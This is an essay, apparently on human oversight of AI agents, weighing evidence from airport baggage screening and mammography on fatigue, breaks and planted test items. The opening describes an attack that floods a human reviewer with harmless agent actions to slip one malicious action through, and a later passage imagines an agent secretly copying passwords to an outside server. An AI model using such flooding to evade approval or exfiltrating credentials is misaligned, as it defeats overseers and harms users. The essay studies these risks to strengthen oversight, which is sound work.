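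Turan's simulation of an attack makes a stronger case for escalating fewer actions. An attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones to wear the reviewer out. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. If it escalates 26%, the attacker gains nothing until there are about 100 harmless actions, but by 250 the reviewer misses the attack 80% of the time under either policy. Escalating less only delays the attacker, so someone still has to notice the flood of actions.

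### Fewer requests and weaker checks

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that fewer approval requests can come with weaker protection. In the experiment, 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second left the decisions to an AI model, and a third set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

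The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But the people who set them blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, 20 percentage points less than people who reviewed every action one by one and about 15 points less than the AI model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and they later approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. They also did not reliably save time, counting the time spent setting rules.

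This suggests that something besides fatigue makes people approve. It is consistent with Turan's model, in which a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would still be fresh after 18 requests. Perhaps setting a rule made reviewers feel that the checking was done, but Yan compared three complete designs and so cannot isolate a cause.

Yan's results also look very different from Anthropic's. The reported figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, and the AI model blocked about 54%. In Anthropic's study, people blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands and the AI model blocked 89%. The tasks differ in many ways, and a layperson can judge spending more easily than a hurried tester can judge a shell command. Unwanted actions were also more common in Yan's study, at seven in 18, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. A prevalence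 effect would make people block a larger share in Yan's study.

### Moving the duty to builders and deployers

None of these designs settles who is to blame when a bad action gets through. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, thinks governments have answered this badly. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on public bodies' use of algorithms, for instance to advise judges on bail. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

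Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. London police officers using live facial recognition thought its matches were right about three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk-scoring software, but typically for the worse, for example by detaining people it recommended for release. However, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Green also accepts that better design might help, for example by having people record their own judgement before they see the machine's, but he doubts it would help enough, because training reduces people's tendency to defer to automation without removing it.

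His second objection would hold even if reviewers became much better. A human check makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and it provides someone to blame. After police in Detroit arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers, who had not chosen it. The police chief later blamed a sloppy investigation, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

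Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies that want to use an algorithm. An agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show through experiments, first with laypeople and then with the professionals who would do the job, that people can oversee the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve the justification, and the agency would have to keep monitoring the oversight. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, he would let the algorithm decide, since too much human involvement could make the results worse.

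Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, which a judge cannot check when making a decision. A reviewer of agents can often find out what a command does before approving it, so reviewers of agents may do better than the record of judges and police suggests. Green's demand for evidence applies more easily to agents. Anthropic's experiment is close to the test Green wants, because it compared people with software on the same decisions before the company changed its default. However, it lacks approval from anyone outside the company.

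In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to apply a similar criticism to agents. They argue that stepping in is only the last part of oversight. Before that, a user needs to know what the agent can and cannot do, see what it is doing and have some control over it. Builders tend to supply a pause button or an approval prompt, which are easier to make, and neglect the rest. A full record of the agent's work does not meet these needs. In one study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words.

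In one laboratory example, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. This required averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed the automatic check. The team found the error only when they examined how the agent had reached the result.

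The case shows what is wrong with checking outputs alone, but it fits poorly with the argument for relying less on attention, because people caught the error by reading closely. They had expert knowledge, they were evaluating the agent rather than trying to get their own work done, and no agent was waiting for an answer. Passi and Singh recommend ways to make such conditions more common. They want builders to let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, and to show only the few signs that matter in a given task. They want deployers to secure access to logs and a right to independent assessment before adopting an agent, and to decide in advance who may halt it. The report does not test whether these measures lead people to catch more errors.

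Passi and Singh expect human oversight always to be necessary, but they object to holding people responsible for systems that nobody designed to be supervised. That position is compatible with the leading case for redesigning the reviewer's job, which Passi co-wrote with Mitchell and colleagues a month later. Mitchell and colleagues cite both Green and *The Oversight Fallacy*, complain that the burden falls almost entirely on users, and assign their own measures to developers and deployers, including limits on what an agent may do without approval and automated checks before a person looks. Roughly, Passi and Singh identify who owes reviewers workable conditions, and Mitchell and colleagues describe what those conditions should be. The two papers differ in emphasis over live review. Mitchell and colleagues insist that someone must judge an agent's actions as they happen, while Passi and Singh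 want systems that can be overseen without continuous monitoring. Having agents stop for review at well-chosen points could satisfy both.

Automating the checks leaves open who is to blame when they fail. Anthropic tells users of auto mode to keep the remaining risk in mind and to choose carefully which tasks they give it. The advice is sensible, but it leaves users partly responsible for actions that the software no longer shows them for approval. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zones" for people in this position, who take the blame for failures that others helped cause. A builder that takes over the checking could avoid this by also accepting responsibility for what its software lets through.

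### The factual questions behind the dispute

Values play some part in these disagreements, above all over who should carry the blame. Most of the rest depends on facts that research could establish:

- Do professionals miss more as a session goes on, and does a break restore them? If it does, Turan's formula favours shifts as much as fewer requests.
- Does planting known errors help reviewers catch real ones, or do they only learn to spot the planted kind?
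- Does a reviewer's score on planted errors reflect how well they do on real problems? Without a valid score, an employer cannot tell whom to retrain, and nobody can supply the proof of effective oversight that Green demands.
- Does a second reader catch what the first one misses? Anthropic's testers added almost nothing to its software, but two people, or a person who saw only the doubtful cases, might do better.
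- Do targets for speed and accuracy change how carefully people look? If so, some of what passes for a limit of attention is the employer's doing.
- Do findings about baggage, mammograms and online posts hold for people who read commands and transcripts?

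## Whether long sessions make reviewers miss more

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuously viewing X-ray images of cabin bags, followed by at least ten minutes without images. It sets similar limits for hold baggage and cargo. The limits rest on the belief that professionals miss more as a session goes on and that time away from the screen helps them recover.

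Screeners can spend the ten minutes on a break or at another post at the checkpoint (Buser, 2023, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*). They might tell passengers how to prepare their bags, check people at the metal detector or search suspicious bags by hand. Airports would like longer sessions because many are moving the screens from the noisy checkpoint to quiet rooms nearby, and each rotation then requires a walk there and back.

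Buser traces the limit to laboratory research on vigilance, where performance often drops after 15 to 20 minutes. The source for this is one unnamed airport security expert, but the limit doesn't seem to have come from studies of baggage screening. The earliest field study of screeners' time on task that Buser found appeared in 2016, a year after the regulation.

### An hour at the screen in the laboratory

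Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested the 20-minute limit on 71 professional screeners, who spent an hour searching X-ray images for guns, knives and homemade bombs. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, as the regulation requires, and the other worked straight through. Everyone did the test twice, some weeks apart, once with threats in one in eight bags and once with threats in half of them.

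Neither group became worse at telling threats from harmless bags. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because people were warming up or getting used to the test. Breaks made no difference to detection, but screeners who worked without them reported more distress. Some were much more affected than others.

The screeners' criterion did change. After the first 20 minutes, they raised fewer false alarms in the test with fewer threats and more in the test with more threats. The researchers had told them how common threats would be, but they apparently adjusted only after experiencing it. Some of what looks like fatigue in a session with rare targets may therefore be people learning how rare they are. That learning seems to happen early, since the criterion stayed about the same for the remaining 40 minutes.

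The finding on sensitivity depends on how one measures it, because d′ assumes that harmless and dangerous items produce equally wide bell curves. In this experiment the curve for dangerous bags was about one and a half times as wide, presumably because some threats are obvious and others are nearly invisible. The researchers therefore preferred a measure that allows for unequal widths:

da = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

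Here s is the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the dangerous one, and was estimated at 0.65 in the experiment. If s is 1, da equals d′. Using da instead of d′ can change the conclusion about whether a reviewer's ability fell. In the invented example earlier, the reluctant reviewer's d′ stayed at about 2.1, but with s at 0.65 their da would fall from 1.99 to 1.81, a modest loss of ability. The researchers rejected d′ because it came out higher when threats were rare. For that to be right, screeners would have had to become both faster and better at spotting threats just because there were fewer of them.

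The experiment is good evidence that a trained person can search for an hour without losing the ability to recognise a gun. It is weaker evidence about an ordinary working day, because even one threat in eight bags is far more than screeners see at a real checkpoint, and nobody is endangered when a threat is missed in the laboratory.

### Evidence from working checkpoints

Many airports can track how well screeners detect threats on the job because they use threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts images of weapons or bombs into X-rays of real bags. It typically does this in 1–4% of bags and records whether the screener notices. The scores may not accurately reflect how well screeners detect real threats, but they can be used to compare detection early and late in a session.

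In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) used TIP to follow screeners at a European airport for four months. They asked 22 people to screen for up to 60 minutes in a quiet room and to stop earlier if they felt tired or lost concentration. Another 19 kept to the 20-minute rule. The long-session group completed 1,170 sessions, averaging 35 minutes, and saw more than 6,000 TIP images. Both groups found about 86% of the planted threats.

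Within the longer sessions, hits fell with time only when images came fast. The study's published estimates allow a rough reconstruction. At a fast pace, the hit rate went from about 87% early in a session to about 81% late in it. At an average pace it went from 87% to 85%, a change small enough to be chance, and at a slow pace it rose a little. (Early and late here mean one standard deviation before and after the average moment, and fast and slow mean one standard deviation above and below the average pace.)

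Meuter and Lacherez had found a similar pattern in TIP data from another airport, where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. The hit rate held steady when screeners saw few images, but when they saw more than 5.4 a minute, it dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes. Buser's thesis gives only this drop, but Buser and colleagues add that the rate was down to 87% by 30 minutes. Screeners were then missing 13 planted threats in 100 instead of six, which is a serious loss. This is the best evidence for stopping at 20 minutes, at least at a busy checkpoint.

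The figure of 5.4 was the median pace at that airport, not a natural limit. The long-session group in Buser's field study averaged about seven images a minute, which Meuter and Lacherez would have counted as fast. Even so, the group's performance did not clearly decline. What counts as too fast probably depends on the equipment, the bags and how much else is going on around the screener.

A much larger study found a decline even within the legal limit. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed two years of data from 1,482 screeners and 642,035 TIP images at a European airport, where sessions lasted about 20 minutes. The hit rate fell with time on task, and somewhat faster when the pace was high. On the same definitions of early and late, the published estimates imply a drop of only about 0.6 percentage points,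 from 87.2% to 86.6%. This is consistent with the smaller field study, which had only a hundredth as many TIP images and could easily have missed a change of that size.

The same screeners worked both at the checkpoint and in a quiet room away from passengers, which made it possible to test whether the checkpoint itself was tiring them. In the quiet room they found about one percentage point more of the planted threats, but their hit rate fell just as steeply over a session. Noise and impatient queues may therefore cause some misses without explaining why screeners miss more as a session goes on.

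The differences between people were far larger than either effect. In Latscha's data, a screener one standard deviation above average would find about 92% of planted threats, while one a standard deviation below average would find about 80%.

### Rubinstein's theory of saved effort

In classic vigilance experiments, people usually respond more slowly as their detection gets worse, and their false alarms often increase. Screeners instead speed up, and they tend to have fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits. Neither of the main explanations of the vigilance decrement fits this pattern well. If attention were running out, tired screeners should slow down. If boredom were the cause, they should do worst when there are few images to look at, but Buser and colleagues found the opposite.

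In 2020, Rubinstein proposed another explanation, the dynamic-allocation resource theory, in which people change how they work to save effort, mostly without deciding to. According to the theory, they spend less time on each image and shift their criterion, so they answer "no threat" more readily. In three experiments, Rubinstein found that whether people slowed down or sped up depended mainly on how they had to respond to the presence or absence of a target, not on whether the task involved searching or who set the pace.

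Much of the airport evidence fits this theory. In Buser's field study, screeners spent less time on each image and sent fewer bags for a hand search as a session went on, and hits fell most when images came quickly, which gave screeners the strongest reason to save effort. The theory also fits the experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues described earlier, in which tired people recovered their accuracy once good work would let them leave sooner.

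Latscha and colleagues found a slightly different pattern, in which screeners became quicker on images where they missed the threat but hardly any quicker on images where they found it. This looks more like giving up the search early than like demanding more evidence before reporting a threat. A screener who searches for less time also sees less, so saving effort could reduce sensitivity as well as raise the criterion.

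The theory is hard to test with airport data, because the TIP records in these studies did not include false alarm rates. Many laboratory tasks have a similar weakness, because they produce too few false alarms for a reliable calculation (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025, *Beyond detection rate*). *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) compared how 99 young adults responded in the first and last parts of a visual task. It found evidence of a shift in criterion, a loss of sensitivity and occasional lapses of attention, all in the same people. Saved effort probably explains a large part of what happens to screeners over a session, but it may not explain all of it.

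### The CO-OPS mammography trial

The largest trial on this question took place in English breast screening, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms. They usually work through the same batch in the same order. If both tire as they go, the women at the end get two tired readers. Having one reader start from the other end would give every woman at least one fairly fresh reader.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this idea in the CO-OPS trial, which covered 46 screening centres for a year, with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read by its two readers in either the same order or opposite orders. In some of the same-order batches, both readers worked backwards, which kept them from guessing which group a batch belonged to.

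| | Opposite order | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers detected | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Cases on which the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The trial was large enough to rule out the gain the researchers had hoped for, one more cancer found for every 2,000 women. The result was the same in the 16 centres where the second reader could not see the first reader's decision.

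The order of cases may not have mattered because readers do not tire, or because tiredness affects the two readers in ways that do not cancel out. To find out, the researchers went back after the trial and analysed the first reader's decision on each case. Between the first and the 40th case in a batch, the chance that the reader found a cancer hardly changed, while the share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

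This result went against predictions based on earlier research. The researchers suggest several explanations, including that laboratory conditions create the decline measured there, that experienced specialists resist it, and that English readers initially recall women on very slight signs, so becoming stricter mostly spares healthy women. A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes. The researchers reply that the decline in laboratory studies is usually complete by about then, but that does not show how readers do after an hour or two. The trial also did not record how many breaks readers took or how tired they felt, and 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their images read as planned.

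### Longer mammography sessions

Many readers go through several batches without stopping. *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, a later analysis of the same trial by Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, covers these longer stretches. The researchers used the time of each decision to work out how many women a reader had assessed since their last break, which they defined as at least 20 minutes without a decision. Readers set their own pace and chose their own breaks. The researchers also had three years of follow-up, so they could count cancers that the screening had missed.

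| Women assessed since the last break | Women recalled |
|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% |
| 40 | 3.99% |
| 100 | 3.69% |
| 200 | 3.24% |

Readers also sped up, from 74 seconds per woman at the start to 55 seconds at the 200th. The share of cancers they found did not change significantly. Half the batches in one arm of the trial ran in reverse order, so the researchers could show that recalls did not fall because difficult cases happened to come first. They conclude that accuracy improves over a session and recommend letting readers work through up to 200 cases without interruption if they wish.

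The evidence for steady detection is less firm than that advice implies. In the study's best estimate, the odds of detecting a cancer fall by 0.2% with every five women. Over 100 women this compounds to about 4%, and the data are compatible with anything from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. The change is not statistically significant, but it could still be real, since cancers are so rare that even a million women give an imprecise estimate.

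An analysis of Norwegian screening, covering 610,104 women and 148 radiologists, found a significant decline, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss it as a partial exception. Over the first 100 cases of a session, cancers detected fell by 5%, or 0.2 per 1,000 women, and false alarms fell by 19%, or 10 per 1,000. The English researchers suggest that detection falls more in Norway because readers there work faster and start with a stricter criterion, so becoming even stricter makes them miss more cancers. They may be right, but the English best estimate of 4% is so close to the Norwegian 5% that there may be little difference to explain. In both countries, readers 100 cases into a session recalled roughly ten fewer women per 1,000 and may have missed an extra 0.2 or 0.3 cancers per 1,000.

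Whether that exchange is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the drop in the recall rate between the start and the 200th case amounts to 28,400 fewer women called back for tests, which is a large reduction for a service with too few clinics. For someone searching for bombs, the misses would matter more.

Breaks partly reversed the shift toward a stricter criterion. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 4.7% after a shorter break, then recalled fewer as they continued. Breaks seem to make people more willing to flag a case, but the study could not show that they helped readers find more cancers.

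### Breaks and the time of day

Newer breast scans show the tissue in thin layers, and a reader may have to go through hundreds of images for one woman. Partridge, Taib and colleagues (2023), in *Take a break*, asked 45 NHS readers to assess 40 of these three-dimensional cases, which took nearly two hours. Of these, 21 readers had breaks and 24 did not. Those without breaks reported more fatigue and blinked more slowly, a physical sign of fatigue, but both groups judged 87% of cases correctly.

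Readers without a break may also have missed more cancers as the session went on. They found a median of 100% in the first half and 90% in the second, while readers with a break stayed at 92%. The difference could be chance, and with only 19 cancers in the whole set, ten percentage points in one half is about one cancer. The researchers also assigned breaks mostly by hospital, not at random, and nearly half the cases were cancers, so the study didn't test searching for something rare. It supports breaks as a remedy for fatigue but leaves their effect on detection open.

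Tiredness late in the day may affect reviewers differently from a long session. Medical Xpress' *Radiologist fatigue, experience affect breast imaging call backs* (2022) describes a study of more than 97,000 breast scans in Rhode Island that compared recall rates by time of day. Among radiologists with up to five years' experience, the odds of recalling a woman after a three-dimensional scan rose by 11.5% with every hour, and would nearly double if that continued for six hours. More experienced radiologists showed no such rise, and neither group showed one with ordinary mammograms.

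The less experienced doctors flagged more as the day went on, whereas the English readers flagged less as a session went on. Both findings can be true, because someone reading at four in the afternoon may have just started a session. Perhaps tired novices flag a case when they cannot decide, to be safe. Ana Lourenco, one of the researchers on the time-of-day study, thinks regular breaks might help, but the study did not test them. It counted recalls and false alarms, and gives no reason to think that the late-day readers missed more cancers.

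### People who could stop when they tired

The best results for long sessions come from people who could decide when to stop. Buser's screeners could have gone on for an hour but stopped after 35 minutes on average. In 129 of the 1,170 sessions they recorded choosing to stop, and for most sessions they gave no reason. The figures for the last 20 minutes of the hour therefore come from sessions in which someone felt able to continue. Making everyone work for the full 60 minutes could produce worse results. Mammography studies have the same problem, because a reader who feels tired after 80 cases can take a break, and the cases they would have read badly never enter the data.

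The laboratory experiment partly fills this gap, since its participants could not stop early and still showed no loss of sensitivity. But each did the task only twice, and those without breaks were more distressed. In the four-month field study, the long-session group reported no more distress than the others and felt more engaged, perhaps because they could stop early. Relief at being away from the checkpoint, or knowing they were taking part in research, may also have helped.

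The participants were also trained professionals who had agreed to take part, which may have helped them hold up better than most people would, but training can't be the whole explanation. Chavaillaz and colleagues had novices screen simulated baggage for an hour with ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked, and Buser and colleagues report that the break schedule made no difference to performance. All the novices had some kind of break, so the experiment shows only that the schedule didn't matter.

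Few studies have tested for the vigilance decrement in real workplaces. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four among the 608 they reviewed. Two of the four were of radar operators. A brief wartime report described a drop in performance after 30 to 45 minutes, while a later study of 16 operators found none. The airport results may also soon be out of date. Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues point out in *Time on Task Effects During Interactive Visual Search* that airports are replacing flat X-rays with three-dimensional scans that screeners can rotate and enlarge. This gives screeners more to do with each bag, which might keep them alert or tire them out.

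Despite these gaps, the evidence does not support the claim that professionals stop being effective after 20 minutes. Detection probably declines a little in ordinary sessions, starting before 20 minutes, but it does not drop suddenly at that point unless the pace is high.

### Session length, pace, breaks and rotation

Sessions of 30 to 40 minutes look reasonable for screeners who work in a quiet room and can stop when they tire. Buser and colleagues propose that range, and it fits the preferences of the 15 screeners who answered a survey. On average, they thought that about 32 minutes was ideal and that it became hard to continue after 39. The researchers want other airports to repeat the remote trial before anyone tries longer sessions at the checkpoint, which is sensible given how badly Meuter and Lacherez's screeners did after 30 busy minutes. There is little reason to impose a time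 limit on mammography readers who set their own pace, provided that the service accepts a stricter criterion late in a session.

The pace of work deserves at least as much attention as the length of sessions. An airport could bring in another screener when images pile up, or shorten sessions at busy times and lengthen them at quiet ones. How much this would help depends on the airport. In Buser's field study, only 15% of images came at a fast pace, so slowing those down would hardly have changed the overall hit rate. Where an employer cannot control the flow of work, keeping the 20-minute limit is an easy precaution.

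The case for breaks rests mainly on how reviewers feel. In both the airport experiment and the study of three-dimensional scans, people who worked without breaks felt worse, and distress that does no harm in one session might do some over a year or lead people to quit. Breaks may also help detection. Some laboratory vigilance experiments, including one by Helton and Russell (2015), have found that breaks reduce the decline, though others have not. In *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, Prendez (2026) reviewed 52 studies of remedies and counted breaks and changes of task among the most sustainable in real workplaces, meaning that they are practical to keep up, not that they are the most effective. Letting people choose when to stop also seems worth trying, since screeners in the field study had that choice and were no less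 accurate for it.

Rotation is harder to judge because none of the airport studies tested it separately. Buser's field study compared screeners who left the screen after 20 minutes with screeners who left later. Both groups then moved to another post or took a break, and nobody stayed at the screen all day. Rotation might work as well as rest, or it might only make a checkpoint easier to staff.

Who does the reviewing is likely to matter more than any of these changes. Out of 100 planted threats, the weaker screener in Latscha's data would miss about 20 and the stronger one about eight, while time at the screen in a normal session accounts for less than one miss. Latscha and colleagues conclude that choosing and training screeners well promises more than moving them to a quieter room. By the same comparison, it also promises more than shortening their sessions.

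## Whether planting known errors helps reviewers catch real ones

The airport studies used planted threats to measure how well screeners performed. Planting threats might also help screeners catch more real ones. If people miss problems partly because problems are rare, an employer can make them more common by planting some. Psychologists have been testing this idea for about twenty years, along with several cheaper ones.

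### Rare targets in the laboratory and in the clinic

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images that imitated baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists later experiments that found the same pattern with letters, road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

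Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the women had cancer. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, report that radiologists missed as many as 30% of the cancers in the clinic, a much larger share than in the session. No patient's care depended on the session, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. The study also suggests that planting a few cases a month can test reviewers without preventing these misses, since radiologists still missed many cancers during the nine months.

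In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues had newly trained airport screeners search five sets of bags, of which only the fourth contained many guns, knives and bombs (*Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Scientific American). The screeners spotted threats better in that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, when threats were rare again. This lasting improvement is the main reason to hope that planting known errors would help reviewers catch real ones.

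### Slowing people down, adding a searcher and adding targets

People search for less time when targets are rare, so Wolfe and colleagues tried forcing them to take longer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that this did not reduce misses in difficult searches. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that searchers often knew they had seen a target but had already pressed the wrong button, and that they caught the mistake when they could correct their last answer. In later experiments with harder searches, people still missed rare targets even when they could change their answers.

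Searching longer seems to help. Among the 141 students Peltier and Becker tested, those who searched longer before answering "no target" did much better on rare targets, with a correlation of 0.79. But software that makes people wait before answering may help little once they have decided that an image is harmless.

A second searcher did not help much in Wolfe's 2007 experiments either. When one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too, and the pair did no better than the better searcher alone. But Kunar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own in which double reading reduced misses, and Wolfe (2024) found that errors in a letter search were mostly random, which would give a second person a good chance of catching them.

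Wolfe and colleagues also tried decoys, extra targets that turn up often. People looking for any kind of tool found more of the rare tools when another tool appeared often. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of bags did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%, even though they were looking for both.

The most successful remedy was to insert short runs of bags in which weapons were common. Participants first practised on 300 bags, half of them with a weapon. They then searched 1,000 bags without feedback, and only 2% of these had a weapon. Ten times during this stretch, the researchers inserted 40 bags, half of them with a weapon, and told participants after each one whether they had been right. Participants' miss rate was then no higher for rare weapons than for frequent ones. They also raised more false alarms, so their ability to tell bags with weapons from bags without them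 stayed about the same.

According to Chen and Howe, two later studies found that bursts improved sensitivity as well as making people more willing to flag. One was the 2013 study of airport screeners, and the other was of specialists who examine cervical cells. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts can restore sensitivity only where rarity had reduced it, which happens with some images but not others.

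### Why a planted error has to resemble the real one

The water bottle failed because people seem to track how often each kind of target appears, rather than how often targets appear overall. Players of a luggage-screening game showed the same tendency. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had far more practice recognising the common items, so expectation may explain only part of the gap.

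Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested how closely planted and real targets must match. They first found that scattering 50 planted targets through the task worked about as well as showing planted targets in a single burst. In the next experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O among similar-looking Ls and Qs. Each target appeared in 10% of 150 ordinary displays. The researchers then mixed in 50 planted displays, circling the target in red after each one. They varied the proportion of Ts to Os among the planted targets, and compared each student's hit rate on ordinary displays with and without planting.

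| Share of planted targets that matched the real one | Matching planted displays, out of 200 displays in all | Gain in hit rate (effect size) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.16, not reliably different from zero |
| 20% | 10 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 25 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 40 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 50 | 0.82 |

The effect size here, d, is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gain across students. It is unrelated to d′. Students searched slightly longer in general when there were planted displays, but they became no better at finding a target the researchers never planted.

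An eye-tracking experiment with 32 students helps explain this. Planting targets raised the hit rate from 68% to about 76%. It changed where students looked more than how thoroughly they searched. Before deciding that a display had no target, they looked at about 16 or 17 of its 24 letters, much as they did without planting. But they looked first at letters that resembled the target planted most often, and they less often missed a target by never looking at it.

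Suppose a company plants transcripts in which an agent deletes files it should have kept, because these are easy to write, but mainly fears an agent that quietly copies passwords to an outside server. If reviewers behave like Becker's students, the planted transcripts will help them notice deletions but not password copying. They might notice less copying if they spend their time looking for deletions, though the students showed no reliable loss of that kind.

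Planted targets need not match the real ones exactly. The guns and knives in Wolfe's bursts were different from those in the ordinary bags, and a frequent tool helped people find a different, rare tool. Becker and colleagues think that a varied set of planted weapons might prompt screeners to look for weapons in general, but they did not test this. Reviewers of agents might likewise learn to look for "anything the user did not authorise", though that category is much more abstract than a tool and has no outline to look for.

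Planting every kind of failure separately would add a lot of review work. In the experiment, 25 matching planted displays among 150 ordinary ones produced a solid gain. At that rate, ten unrelated kinds of failure would need 250 planted items for every 150 real ones, so an employer would have to choose which kinds to plant, presumably by how much harm each could do. The employer could also assign different kinds of failure to different reviewers. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, cite an experiment in which misses fell when different people looked for different targets. In their own experiments, larger rewards for rarer targets reduced the prevalence effect but did not remove it.

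### Planted targets or a second reader

Chen and Howe asked whether the time reviewers spend on planted errors would be better spent on double reading. In the breast screening service of the Australian state of Victoria, as in England, two readers examine every mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. If only one person read each image, each reader would have half as many real images to read and could use the time saved to read planted ones.

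The researchers tested this mostly on undergraduates, with seven pairs doing the double reading. In the first experiment, participants searched a noisy background for a faint letter T, which appeared in 4% of the real images. For single readers, the researchers planted about 70 extra images with a T for every 100 real ones, raising the share with a T to 44%. They told participants about the planting and the reason for it, since a hospital could not deceive its radiologists. Participants got feedback only on the planted images, and other people checked any real images they flagged.

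The second experiment replaced the letters with pale discs that looked more like tumours. A disc with a fuzzy edge counted as malignant and one with a sharp edge as benign. The researchers calculated the odds that each measure was really higher with planting than with double reading:

| Measure | Letters | Simulated tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| False alarm rate | 6 to 1 | over 1,000 to 1 |
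| Sensitivity (d′) | 3 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |

In both experiments, the odds were 11 to 1 that planting made people more willing to flag. With the simulated tumours, false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%. For comparison, breast screening readers in England recall about 4% of women for further tests. Chen and Howe considered the false alarm rate far too high for a cancer screening service and advised against a clinical trial.

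This result counts less against planting than it seems to, because Chen and Howe compared planting with adding a second reader, not with a single reader working without planted targets. A single reader with planted targets had about the same sensitivity as two readers without them. The checking rules may also have inflated the false alarms. Two people in turn could uphold a single reader's flag, whereas in double reading, a flag raised by only one of the pair went to one person. Every planted image contained a target, so the feedback could show readers their misses but not their false alarms. Including harmless images with feedback might limit false alarms, although Wolfe's bursts did include them and false alarms still rose.

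Planting could also take more time than the researchers intended. They limited the number of images to keep the workload similar, but in the letter experiment people who were shown planted targets took 23 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds in double reading.

### Better detection or more flagging

Becker and colleagues had a better result, since hits rose while false alarms stayed around 2% or below. They take this as a sign that planting improved sensitivity, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because a shift in criterion would barely change a false alarm rate this low. In their last experiment, planting raised hits from 68.7% to 74.4%. If a shift in criterion alone caused that increase, a false alarm rate of 1% would rise to only about 1.5%, or less than one extra false alarm per student. The researchers acknowledge that they could not calculate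 d′. Their eye-tracking data are more persuasive, because people who look at the right place sooner have become better at searching, not just more willing to say yes.

Evidence from real workplaces is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted threat image projection (TIP) detected more threats than airports that had not, and screeners said TIP made the work more engaging. The airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, and TIP results in the United States are classified.

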